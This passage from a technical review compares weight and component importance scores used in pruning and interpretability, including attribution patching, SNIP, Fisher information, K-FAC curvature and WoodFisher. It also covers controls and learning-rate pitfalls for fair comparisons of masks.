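Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, so it takes a lot of compute, the same problem that led Lee and colleagues to develop SNIP. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the method as a Taylor expansion. Let a be a component's activation, a + δ its value on the other prompt, and M an output measure such as a logit gap. The exact effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as

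attribution score = ∇M·δ

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a. Putting the weight w in place of a, the loss in place of M, and −w in place of δ gives −g·w, which is the SNIP score before the absolute value.

| Method | What changes | New value | What the researcher measures | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | a weight w | 0 | loss | −w·∂L/∂w |
| Activation × gradient | an activation a | 0 | loss | −a·∂L/∂a |
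| Attribution patching | an activation a | its value on another prompt | usually a logit gap | δ·∂M/∂a |

The match can be exact to first order. If a unit has no bias term, summing w·g over its incoming weights gives its total input times the slope s. The first-order estimate of the effect of patching that total input to zero is the same number with the opposite sign. With the same loss and examples, the two methods therefore agree to first order on which units matter. Taking the absolute value of each weight's score before summing breaks the equality.

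So whether a score is a pruning score or a mechanistic score depends partly on what the researcher differentiates and which contrast defines the loss. Researchers already use pruning scores to localize computation. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses SNIP's formula to extract the circuit for a feature in an image network, and Zhang and colleagues list magnitude analysis and gradient detection as localization methods alongside causal attribution.

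Attribution patching does differ from SNIP in that it contrasts two prompts. If a component has the same activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt and the Colosseum prompt, δ is zero and so is its attribution score, even if the model needs that component to produce any text at all. SNIP compares each weight with zero, so weights of general use can score high. Both methods leave the choice of measure open. If attribution patching on the Paris–Rome logit gap beats SNIP on ordinary loss but only ties with SNIP on the same logit gap, the advantage came from the measure and not from working with activations.

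Attribution patching also has the weaknesses of a first-order estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution scores with true patching effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. On the task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the error was 18% for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. On factual recall, it was 53% for the same Llama model and 61% for Gemma-2-9B. These errors are large for a method used to locate facts, although the factual tests corrupted prompts with a random token, which may produce less natural changes than swapping a name.

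The main source of error was curvature in the layers after the patched component, so Zhang and Wang restore the second-order term, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of M for that component's activations. It corresponds to the ½·h·w² term in *Optimal Brain Damage*. For Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the term cut the error on the names task from 19.8% to 8.4%, but on factual recall only from 53.2% to 50.5%. For the smaller Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the names task from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a single second-order step. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

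The rankings are more reliable than the estimated values. Attribution patching recovered 19 of the top 20 heads for the names task in GPT-2. It missed a head with a known role, which ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a good circuit. The reason is much the same as why the effects of deleting weights separately may not add up to the effect of deleting them together.

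### Shuffling masks within layers

A mask specifies how many weights to keep in each layer and which ones. In 2020, two groups separated the effects of these choices by computing a mask at initialization, randomly shuffling it within each layer, and training the network. If accuracy stays the same, the choice of individual weights within each layer did not improve it.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, applied this to SNIP and two other methods on image classifiers, and none lost accuracy. Computing the masks from images with scrambled pixels and random labels didn't reduce accuracy either, as long as the network then trained on real data. They also tested "random tickets", which use no scores. These keep a larger share of the weights in early layers than in late ones, following a simple formula, and choose the weights within each layer at random. The table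 gives accuracy for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The unpruned network reached 74.6%.

| Method | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 98% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 70.0 | 64.8 | 48.0 |
| GraSP (a score based on gradient flow) | 70.1 | 67.1 | 59.3 |
| Random tickets | 69.7 | 66.8 | 60.1 |

SNIP's collapse at 98% probably comes from how many weights it keeps in each layer, since Su and colleagues note that it can leave some layers with very few.

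Frankle and colleagues found the same for SNIP, GraSP, magnitude and a fourth method, SynFlow, in tests that included ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Every method kept its accuracy or improved when they shuffled the mask. Deleting the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest did hurt SNIP and magnitude, so the scores carried some information, but the useful part was how many weights each layer kept. For magnitude, those numbers depend on standard initialization, which gives each layer's weights a different spread. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. They also tested the digit network in which Lee and colleagues had traced outlines. Shuffling erased any such outline, but SNIP's accuracy fell only at the higher levels of pruning.

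These tests use untrained networks, whose weights are random and have no learned roles yet, so it is not very surprising that one choice of weights within a layer works as well as another. Some methods can still do better. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents one whose masks, found at or soon after initialization, lose accuracy when shuffled, especially when they keep few weights.

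Frankle and colleagues repeated the shuffle on trained image classifiers, retraining each network after pruning. This time, accuracy with magnitude masks depended on which individual weights the masks kept. On ResNet-20, the original masks matched full accuracy with up to 73.8% of the weights pruned, and shuffled masks only up to 49%. Shuffling SNIP masks reduced accuracy a little on ResNet-20, hardly at all on VGG-16, and clearly more on ResNet-18. So even in a trained network, a SNIP mask may do well mostly because of how many weights it keeps in each layer.

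*Movement Pruning* offers indirect evidence that, in pretrained language models, it matters which individual weights are kept and not only how many are kept in each layer. Sanh and colleagues ranked BERT's weights both within each matrix and across the whole network. When weights are ranked within each matrix, magnitude and movement masks keep the same number in every matrix, so any performance gap must come from which weights they keep. With 3% of the weights kept, switching between the two rankings changed movement pruning's SQuAD result by 2.3 points, and it made little difference otherwise. Movement pruning beat magnitude pruning by about 22 points at 3%, far more than layer counts can explain. The evidence is indirect because it compares two informed masks, not a mask with a shuffled version of itself.

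Mechanistic work can use the same kind of control. Cavus and colleagues compared their nine neurons with a layer-matched random mask, which has the same number of selections in each layer and matrix as the mask under test. If a mechanistic mask beats only an ordinary random mask, its advantage may come just from selecting the right layers.

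## Fisher information scores

Fisher information measures how the model's predictions respond to a weight, whereas the gradient scores measure how the loss responds. The definition of Fisher information doesn't require labels, but most researchers compute it from the loss gradient on labeled data, which makes it more similar to the gradient scores.

### Definition and procedure

For an input x, a language model gives every possible next token y a probability p(y|x). The Fisher information matrix F has one entry for each pair of weights:

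F_ij = average of (∂log p(y|x)/∂w_i) · (∂log p(y|x)/∂w_j)

The average runs over inputs x from the data and outputs y drawn from the model's own probabilities. A weight's Fisher score is its diagonal entry, where i = j, which is the average squared slope for that weight.

Moving one weight by a small amount d changes the predicted probabilities by about ½·F_ii·d², measured as KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). F_ii is the weight's Fisher score, its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix would have a billion billion entries, so most methods compute only the diagonal. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) uses this relation between F_ii and KL divergence to justify its FISH Mask, which selects the weights with the highest Fisher scores for fine-tuning.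 The paper leaves out the factor ½, which doesn't affect the ranking.

To compute the scores, a researcher runs the model on each example, picks an output label, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and squares every entry. The scores are the averages of these squares over the examples. This may not take much data, since Sung and colleagues' masks worked as well with 32 examples as with many more.

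### True and empirical Fisher

Implementations differ in whether they draw the label from the model's probabilities, which gives the true Fisher, or take it from the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Statisticians often call the true Fisher "empirical" too, because its inputs come from data, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*.

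Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with either "Paris" or "Rome", and gives "Paris" a probability of 99%. Let z be the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit. The slope of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.01 for "Paris" and −0.99 for "Rome". The empirical Fisher squares only the slope for the correct label, which gives 0.01² = 0.0001. The true Fisher weights each squared slope by the probability of that completion, which gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. This equals the curvature of the loss in z, so the empirical value is 99 times too small.

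Suppose the model is confidently wrong and gives "Paris" only 1%. The true Fisher is still 0.0099, but the empirical Fisher rises to 0.98, so it weights this mistake almost 10,000 times as heavily as the correct answer. If a researcher computes the empirical Fisher on a list of facts, the mask may mostly reflect the facts the model gets wrong.

Kunstner and colleagues make the same point for squared-error losses, where the Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first is made of products of the output's gradients, and the second is the error r times the output's curvature. The true Fisher equals the first term, while the empirical Fisher multiplies that term by r². As the errors go to zero, the true Fisher therefore approaches the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher goes to zero.

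Kunstner and colleagues argue that the common defense, that the two versions agree near a minimum, holds only if the model can match the real distribution of the data and there is enough data for its size. Large networks can fit almost every training example, so the gradients for individual examples nearly vanish. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. In their logistic regression examples, the two versions disagreed for models with at least 85% accuracy and agreed for one with 73%.

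Their main concern is optimization, where a matrix of the wrong scale gives steps of the wrong size. A mask only needs the right ranking, so an error in scale could do less harm. Singh and Alistarh (2020) defend the empirical Fisher on these grounds in *WoodFisher*, their pruning method. In their small image networks, it had much the same structure as the Hessian and differed mainly in scale. Individual gradients also did not vanish.

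Sung and colleagues compared the two versions for fine-tuning masks and got the same average score, 82.5, on a set of language tasks. This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because they computed the masks through a new, randomly initialized output layer and most of the tasks have two classes. If such a layer gives both classes a probability near 50%, the slopes are about 0.5 and −0.5, so their squares are about equal whichever label one picks. This is very different from a pretrained model that is nearly certain of a memorized passage, which is a more relevant case for localization.

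Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical version, so computation is not a good reason to prefer the empirical version. However, the estimate is noisy when the model is confident. In the 99% example, the rare label "Rome" accounts for 99% of the true Fisher value but is drawn only 1% of the time.

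The empirical version remains common in unlearning research. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses data labels and calls the result the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so readers have to check the formula to know which version a paper uses.

### Squaring a batch average

The order of squaring and averaging also matters. In the three-weight model, the gradients are (−0.1, −1, −2) on case A and (0.1, 1, −2) on case B. Squaring each and then averaging gives the correct Fisher scores, (0.01, 1, 4). Averaging first gives (0, 0, −2), and squaring that gives (0, 0, 4), which incorrectly assigns w1 and w2 scores of zero.

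For any weight, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance of the gradient across examples. The scores of w1 and w2 consist only of variance. With random batches of b examples, the expected result of squaring batch averages is

(mean gradient)² + variance / b

As b grows, the variance term disappears and the score becomes the squared gradient magnitude. An experiment that compares "Fisher" with "gradient magnitude" could therefore be comparing two versions of the same score.

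*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that the mistake is widespread. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square the batch gradient directly. Van de Ven tested five ways of computing the scores in elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old tasks while a network learns new ones. On a sequence of small image tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact true Fisher, 83.8% with one sampled label, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with squared gradient averages over batches of 128, and 69.5% without any protection. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the evidence for the exact version's advantage, which van de Ven calls substantial, is modest. The effect was clearer on an easier digit benchmark, where the batched version needed a penalty setting orders of magnitude larger to work well.

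Squaring batch averages is less harmful when the mean gradient is near zero, as in a converged network. In that case it divides every score by about the batch size b, which doesn't change the ranking except through noise. Singh and Alistarh deliberately square averages over batches of 100 to use more examples with little extra computation. On a new fine-tuning task, the mean gradient is usually not zero, so the ranking can change. Drawing labels from the model also avoids the bias, because the expected slope is then zero for every input. In the Paris example, the expected slope is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

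### Sensitivity and deletion

Papers use the name "Fisher" for two scores. One is the Fisher score, which measures sensitivity to a small change in a weight, whatever the weight's current value.

Elastic weight consolidation, from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, uses it to hold weights in place. After a network learns a task, the method adds a penalty to the loss for the next task:

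(λ/2) · F_i · (w_i − old w_i)²

summed over all weights, where λ sets the overall strength. Weights with high scores can hardly move, and those with low scores can change freely. FISH Mask does the opposite and trains the weights with high scores. Selective synaptic dampening, from Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrinks weights whose score on the forget set is much higher than on the full training data. If the score is 20 times as high, the weight can shrink to a twentieth of its size. So researchers have used the same score to choose which weights to freeze, train and nearly delete.

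The second score estimates the deletion effect. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, start from the same Taylor series as *Optimal Brain Damage*, drop the first-order term, and put the empirical Fisher in place of the curvature h:

deletion effect ≈ ½ · F · w²

In the three-weight model, this gives ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02 for w1, ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 for w2, and 0 for w3. These values are the exact effects of deleting each weight.

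The match depends on three features of the example. First, the first-order term, −g·w, is zero for all three weights, because the loss has zero gradient in w1 and w2, and w3 is zero. Second, the output is linear in the weights, so its second derivatives are zero and the true Fisher equals the Hessian. Third, both errors have size 1. Half the squared error corresponds to predictions with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, so errors of size 1 make the empirical Fisher equal the true one. If the targets were 1.3 and 1.1 instead of 2.2 and 0.2, the errors would be 0.1. Deleting w2 would still raise the loss by 0.5, but the empirical estimate would be 0.005.

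Real networks generally lack all three features. Theis and colleagues found that restoring the first-order term made their pruning worse, while Singh and Alistarh report that it improved theirs. The difference may come from how well each network had converged or how each method estimates curvature.

The score ½·F·w² equals half the average of (w·g)² over examples, so it squares the per-example SNIP scores instead of taking their absolute values. It uses only first derivatives, although it looks like a second-order score. On a single example, it ranks weights in the same order as SNIP. Like SNIP, it doesn't change under rescaling, although F by itself does.

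A ratio of Fisher scores has this property too, because w² cancels. Selective synaptic dampening would therefore select the same weights with either score.

For whole components, the Fisher score and the deletion estimate can differ only by a constant factor. Theis and colleagues multiply each feature map (a channel of an image network) by a gate that equals 1, and compute the gate's Fisher score. The deletion estimate is half this score, because the gate's squared value is also 1. The gate's gradient is the activation times the activation's gradient, summed over positions, so the Fisher score is a squared version of the activation × gradient score.

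Fisher scores can also be summed or averaged over groups of weights. In their paper *LayerNorm*, ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024) averaged empirical Fisher scores within each type of component in BERT. LayerNorm parameters, which scale and shift the hidden state and make up 0.015% of the model, had the highest average. This isn't very surprising, since one LayerNorm parameter affects a whole dimension of the hidden state, while a matrix weight affects a single connection. Summing the scores instead of averaging them could favor the large matrices.

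### Fisher scores as evidence about location

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used Fisher scores to test whether two tasks depend on the same weights. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. When the shuffles differed greatly, the tasks' Fisher scores overlapped little in early layers but more near the output, where the tasks share labels. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) applies a similar test to models that process images and text. It compares questions about who a person is with questions about visible features such as hair color, and finds the least overlap in the language model's MLP blocks.

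Low Fisher scores need more caution than high ones, because a low score is weak evidence that a behavior doesn't depend on a weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout. Noise that was larger for weights with low scores did less harm than uniform noise, so the scores were informative. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the scores, did about as much harm as the noise that was larger for low-scoring weights.

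A change in Fisher scores is also hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses empirical Fisher scores to compare models before and after unlearning. It treats a large shift as a sign of structural change, but not as proof that the knowledge is gone.

### Interactions between weights

Like *Optimal Brain Damage*, the diagonal Fisher leaves out interactions between weights. In the three-weight model, its estimate does not include the extra 0.2 of loss from deleting w1 and w2 together. Including the off-diagonal entry for that pair would add it back.

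Block methods keep the entries for weights in the same group and drop the rest. WoodFisher does this with the empirical Fisher, and also adjusts the remaining weights in a block after each deletion. Its score is

w² / (2 · [F⁻¹]_ii)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the block. In the three-weight model, x1 is always a tenth of x2, so either of the first two weights can replace the other. If w2 goes to zero and w1 rises from 2 to 12, every output stays the same. The deletion effect of w2 is 0.5 with the other weights fixed and zero if they can adjust. (The block has no inverse in this case, so WoodFisher's usual small addition to the diagonal would give a score close to zero.) An ablation test holds the other weights fixed, so WoodFisher's score estimates something different from what the ablation measures.

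Singh and Alistarh pruned a small image classifier without retraining. Once more than 30% of the weights were pruned, the diagonal Fisher did worse than plain magnitude, even with 16,000 examples. WoodFisher was about 5 points more accurate than magnitude pruning across the whole network at 70% pruned, and about 10 points more accurate at 80%. Larger Fisher blocks gave steadily better results. Part of these gains may come from adjusting the surviving weights, which magnitude pruning doesn't do, so it's unclear how much better the mask itself was. With retraining, the advantage was small. On ImageNet with 80% of the weights pruned, WoodFisher reached 76.8% accuracy and magnitude reached 76.6%.

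K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes a block out of a whole weight matrix. The gradient of the weight from input j to output i is s_i·a_j, where a_j is the input and s_i the slope for the output. K-FAC averages the products of inputs and the products of slopes separately, and multiplies the results:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

Here A holds the averages of a_j·a_l, G holds the averages of s_i·s_k, and ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while K-FAC stores two matrices of about 17 million entries each.

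*AI Engram* (2026) states that this saving assumes that layers don't interact and that, within a layer, the inputs are independent of the slopes. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the second assumption fails in practice and that a refinement called EK-FAC corrects for this. If the inputs and slopes are independent, the estimate ½·F·w² ranks weights that feed the same output exactly as Wanda does, by the same argument that links Wanda to *Optimal Brain Damage*.

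### Curvature as the interpretability method

K-FAC can also rank directions in a weight matrix instead of single weights. A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) confine edits to low-curvature directions to preserve the model's other abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses the ranking to explain what the directions do.

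Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that these sharp directions differ between examples, so each looks flat when curvature is averaged over a large dataset. Low average curvature should therefore mark memorization. Directions that many inputs share keep a high average and should mark general mechanisms.

They computed A and G for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens, with labels sampled from the model. They then ranked the directions by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones that together held 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. The ranking does not account for how strongly the matrix uses each direction, so it is a sensitivity score used to choose what to delete.

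They compared the edit with two others. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to delete from examples of memorized text. SVD (singular value decomposition) uses no data and ranks a matrix's directions by their size within the matrix, much as weight magnitude ranks individual weights. The table gives the share of memorized passages that each model still reproduces exactly.

| Model and edit | Training text | Historical quotes | Perplexity |
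|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

K-FAC and SVD both suppress the quotes far better than BalancedSubnet, which was not given them. But on the larger model K-FAC and SVD are nearly tied. They differ by about seven passages out of 512 on the quotes, and SVD is slightly ahead on training text and perplexity. The results on memorized text in that model are therefore little evidence that curvature identifies anything a data-free score would miss. K-FAC has a clearer advantage on the 1B model and on an image classifier trained with some random labels. In the classifier, both edits cut recall of the random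 labels to 3.5%, but K-FAC restored the correct label for 66.5% of the images and SVD for 58.9%.

The more distinctive finding is that the K-FAC edit affected other tasks unevenly. The 7B model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied, but only 74–86% on facts from memory and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

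This supports the idea that facts and arithmetic depend on narrowly used directions. It doesn't show that the model memorizes arithmetic, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions might instead be used for precise calculation. A stronger test of curvature's role would tune an SVD edit to produce the same level of recitation, then check whether it also harms arithmetic while sparing logic.

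### Every score on the three-weight model

The table lists the scores for w = (2, 1, 0). "Per example" means taking the absolute value or square before averaging. The movement scores are computed after two gradient evaluations, with a step of 0.2 between them.

| Score | w1 | w2 | w3 | Top weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2 | 1 | 0 | w1 |
| Input norm | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.83 | w3 |
| Wanda | 0.28 | 1.41 | 0 | w2 |
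| Gradient magnitude, mean gradient | 0 | 0 | 2 | w3 |
| Gradient magnitude, per example | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | w3 |
| SNIP, mean gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| SNIP, per example | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | w2 |
| Movement | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | w3 |
| Fisher, per example | 0.01 | 1 | 4 | w3 |
| Fisher, squared batch average | 0 | 0 | 4 | w3 |
| ½ · Fisher · w² | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | w2 |
| **True deletion effect** | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | w2 |
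| **True training effect** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | w3 |

Magnitude picks w1, which is the wrong choice for either test. The working deletion estimates pick w2, while gradient magnitude and Fisher pick w3.

Selecting w3 by Fisher score is less robust than selecting it by gradient magnitude because the Fisher ranking, like the input-norm ranking, depends on the units of x3. If the values of x3 were 0.02 and −0.02, the Fisher score of w3 would drop to 0.0004, the lowest of the three. The mean gradient would still rank w3 first because it is zero for the other two weights. Squaring the batch-average gradient, which is a mistake when computing Fisher scores, would also rank w3 first, so this mistake can improve a mask for training.

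## Setting up a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, a mechanistic mask and a baseline such as weight magnitude differ only in which parameters they select. In published comparisons, the methods often differ in other ways, or it is unclear whether they do. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) reviewed 64 papers that each propose a way to fine-tune a model by training few parameters. Of these, 63 compared methods on the same starting model and 62 on the same data, but only 25 established that all the relevant conditions matched, including which parts of the model and how many parameters each method trained. Most of the rest were unclear, so their comparisons may still have been fair.

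### Units and budgets

Every baseline should select the same unit as the mechanistic mask, whether that is weights, neurons or heads. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained random subsets of a language model's weights and froze the rest. Scattered weights worked better than whole columns of a weight matrix, and the gap grew as the number of trained weights fell. If a mechanistic method selects whole neurons and its random control selects scattered weights, the result depends on the unit as well as the location.

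The budget should count trainable parameters, because components differ in size. Ha Xuan and colleagues placed LoRA adapters on the components each method selected. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For an m × n matrix, the two have r(m + n) parameters in total, where the rank r sets how thin they are. In the model used in the team's experiments, an MLP block has three 4,096 × 12,288 matrices, so its rank-8 adapters have 393,216 parameters. A rank-4 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix has 32,768, a twelfth as many. Two masks with the same number of components could therefore train very different numbers of parameters, so the team held every method to about 15 million.

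Parameters that several components share should be counted only once. In this model, each group of four heads shares its key and value matrices. The adapters also cover whole matrices, so selecting one head trains parameters that affect others. Two masks that select different heads in the same layer may therefore train mostly the same parameters, which means the test distinguishes heads less finely than the scores do.

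Two methods can also select the same total number of weights but divide them differently among layers. *GEM* (2025) describes a method that trains 0.1% of a model's weights. With an OPT language model on sentiment classification, changing only how the method divided these weights among layers raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.5%. The paper's random and top-gradient baselines train the same number of weights in every layer, so they differ from the proposed method both in how they choose weights and in how they divide them among layers.

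Finally, frozen weights must not change during training. Setting their gradients to zero may not be enough, because weight decay still shrinks them and leftover momentum can move them. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, held frozen weights at their original values and reset their momentum at every step.

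### Examples and scoring costs

All scores that use data should use the same examples, none of them from the test set. Ha Xuan and colleagues used 64 prompts or prompt pairs for each score. For patching, they kept only pairs where the model gave the clean answer a probability of at least 55% on the clean prompt and at most 45% on the corrupted one, but they describe no such filter for activation norm. Filtering makes sense for patching, because there must be an effect to restore. The scores that take less compute should then use the filtered prompts too, so that the filter doesn't affect the comparison.

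Some methods use an extra dataset. *GD-FPS* (Yang, Wei and Lin, 2025) scores a weight by its magnitude multiplied by the relative growth of its input activations from pretraining data to task data. This requires 12,800 pretraining images that a gradient score doesn't need.

A comparison should also report how long scoring takes. Ha Xuan and colleagues spent about 100 minutes on patching and 10 to 15 minutes on training and testing one adapted model. Someone using magnitude instead could have trained and tested seven to ten models in the time patching took, then kept the best. This weakens a claim that patching is a practical way to choose what to train, but not a claim about where the model computes something.

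Gradient scores can also require a lot of memory, as much as full fine-tuning when gradients are computed for every weight. Yang and colleagues report that their score, which needs only forward passes, used almost 18 times less peak memory than gradient selection and was over 2.7 times faster.

### Control masks

A comparison needs four controls besides the cheap scores. Each rules out a different explanation for a good result.

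| Control | What a tie with the mechanistic mask suggests |
|---|---|
| No mask (train everything, or delete nothing) | Restricting training didn't help or hurt, or the deleted parts weren't needed |
| Random mask | Any selection of this size does as well |
| Layer-matched random mask | The choice of layers may matter, but the choice within them doesn't |
| Lowest-scoring parameters | The ranking contains no useful information for this test |

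The shuffling tests on pruning masks used the layer-matched control. With any random control, a single draw can mislead. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examines attention heads that earlier methods had identified as important for processing images. For each set of heads, it draws 20 layer-matched random sets and ranks the original among them. If k of R random sets do at least as well as the original, the p-value is

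p = (k + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random control sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004. In a test of how well sets of heads could steer the model, none did significantly better than its controls (p ≥ 0.14). Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one would have depended heavily on which set was drawn.

How much the results vary between random draws depends on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first used one layer-matched draw per test, then added eight more. For OLMo 1B, the standard deviation across draws was only 0.4 percentage points, and the original draw was at the median. For Pythia 1B, the results depended mostly on the draw. The paper describes one draw as adequate when the random effect is small and close to the baseline, but a researcher can't tell from one draw whether others would give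 the same result.

What a random control tests can change depending on whether the random sets may include the components under test and whether the mask stays fixed during training. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* excludes the heads under test from its random sets, which gives a cleaner contrast. But if a mask selects half the heads in a layer, only one set of the same size remains to draw. *SliceFine* (2025) reports good results from training a random 10% of the weights in each matrix of RoBERTa, an early language model, but it redraws the mask at intervals. After ten independent draws, about 65% of the weights would have been trained (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is a much weaker restriction than a fixed 10% mask.

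Cavus and colleagues propose an even stricter control for neurons, though they have not yet run it. It draws random neurons from those whose activity correlates strongly with that of the selected neurons. If a mask beats this control, the selected neurons have some property that similar neurons don't share.

### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and a poor choice is probably the easiest way to get a misleading result in a training test. Xu and Zhang showed how much it matters by fine-tuning OPT language models of three sizes on 11 datasets, with 1,000 training examples from each. Each weight in the query and value matrices of the attention blocks had the same small chance of being selected for training, and the selection then stayed fixed. For each method and dataset, they searched six learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 and averaged three runs. The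 table gives the average score over the 11 datasets.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.36 | 62.04 | 62.06 | 60.59 | 57.03 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.16 | 70.81 | 70.88 | 70.34 | 66.68 |
| OPT-13B | 75.82 | 75.86 | 75.83 | 76.06 | 75.15 |

LoRA trained parameters equal to 0.051% of the 13B model, about half as many as the 0.1% mask and 51 times as many as the 0.001% mask. The sparsest mask still came within a point of LoRA. Differences much smaller than a point mean little here. The 13B model's average was 1.1 points higher with a 10% mask than with a 5% mask, and a single dataset accounts for the whole difference.

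These results required unusually large learning rates. The table shows the best rate that Xu and Zhang found for Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification.

| What trains | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.000001 | 94.7% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 95.4% |
| Random 1% | 0.0001 | 95.4% |
| Random 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.5% |
| Random 0.01% | 0.01 | 95.5% |
| Random 0.001% | 0.05 | 95.5% |

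On the OPT models, the best rate was sometimes 0.1, the highest in the search, so some of the sparsest masks might have done better with higher rates.

Their explanation is that a sparser mask makes the loss flatter. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 1,000 weights and is 1 too low, and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −1. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step raises each weight by 0.001 and the output by 1, which removes the error. With a rate above 0.002, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, and training diverges.

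If we train only ten of the weights at a rate of 0.001, the first step raises the output by 0.01, and 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. At a rate of 0.1, one step removes all the error. The curvature along the direction of training has fallen from 1,000 to 10, so the highest stable rate has risen from 0.002 to 0.2. The solution is also further away. Ten weights moving by 0.1 each cover a Euclidean distance of 0.32, while 1,000 weights moving by 0.001 each cover 0.03.

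Xu and Zhang prove a version of this for linear regression, where the largest curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of weights trained. In the OPT models, they measured lower curvature and longer distances for sparser masks. Results at small learning rates also kept improving with more training, which suggests that those runs had failed because training stopped too early. The proof concerns plain gradient descent, so it doesn't directly cover the experiments, which used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step. But AdamW moves every trainable weight by roughly the learning rate, so training fewer weights should still change the output less per step.

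A shared learning rate can make a random mask look weaker than an informed one, even when both contain the same number of weights. Suppose each of the ten weights in the informed mask multiplies an input of 3, and each of the ten in the random mask multiplies an input of 1. The curvature of the loss is then 90 for the informed mask and 10 for the random one. At a learning rate of 1/90, one training step removes all of the error with the informed mask but only 11% with the random mask. At a rate of 1/10, the random mask would also remove all of it in one step, so the informed mask's apparent advantage comes only from the choice of learning rate.

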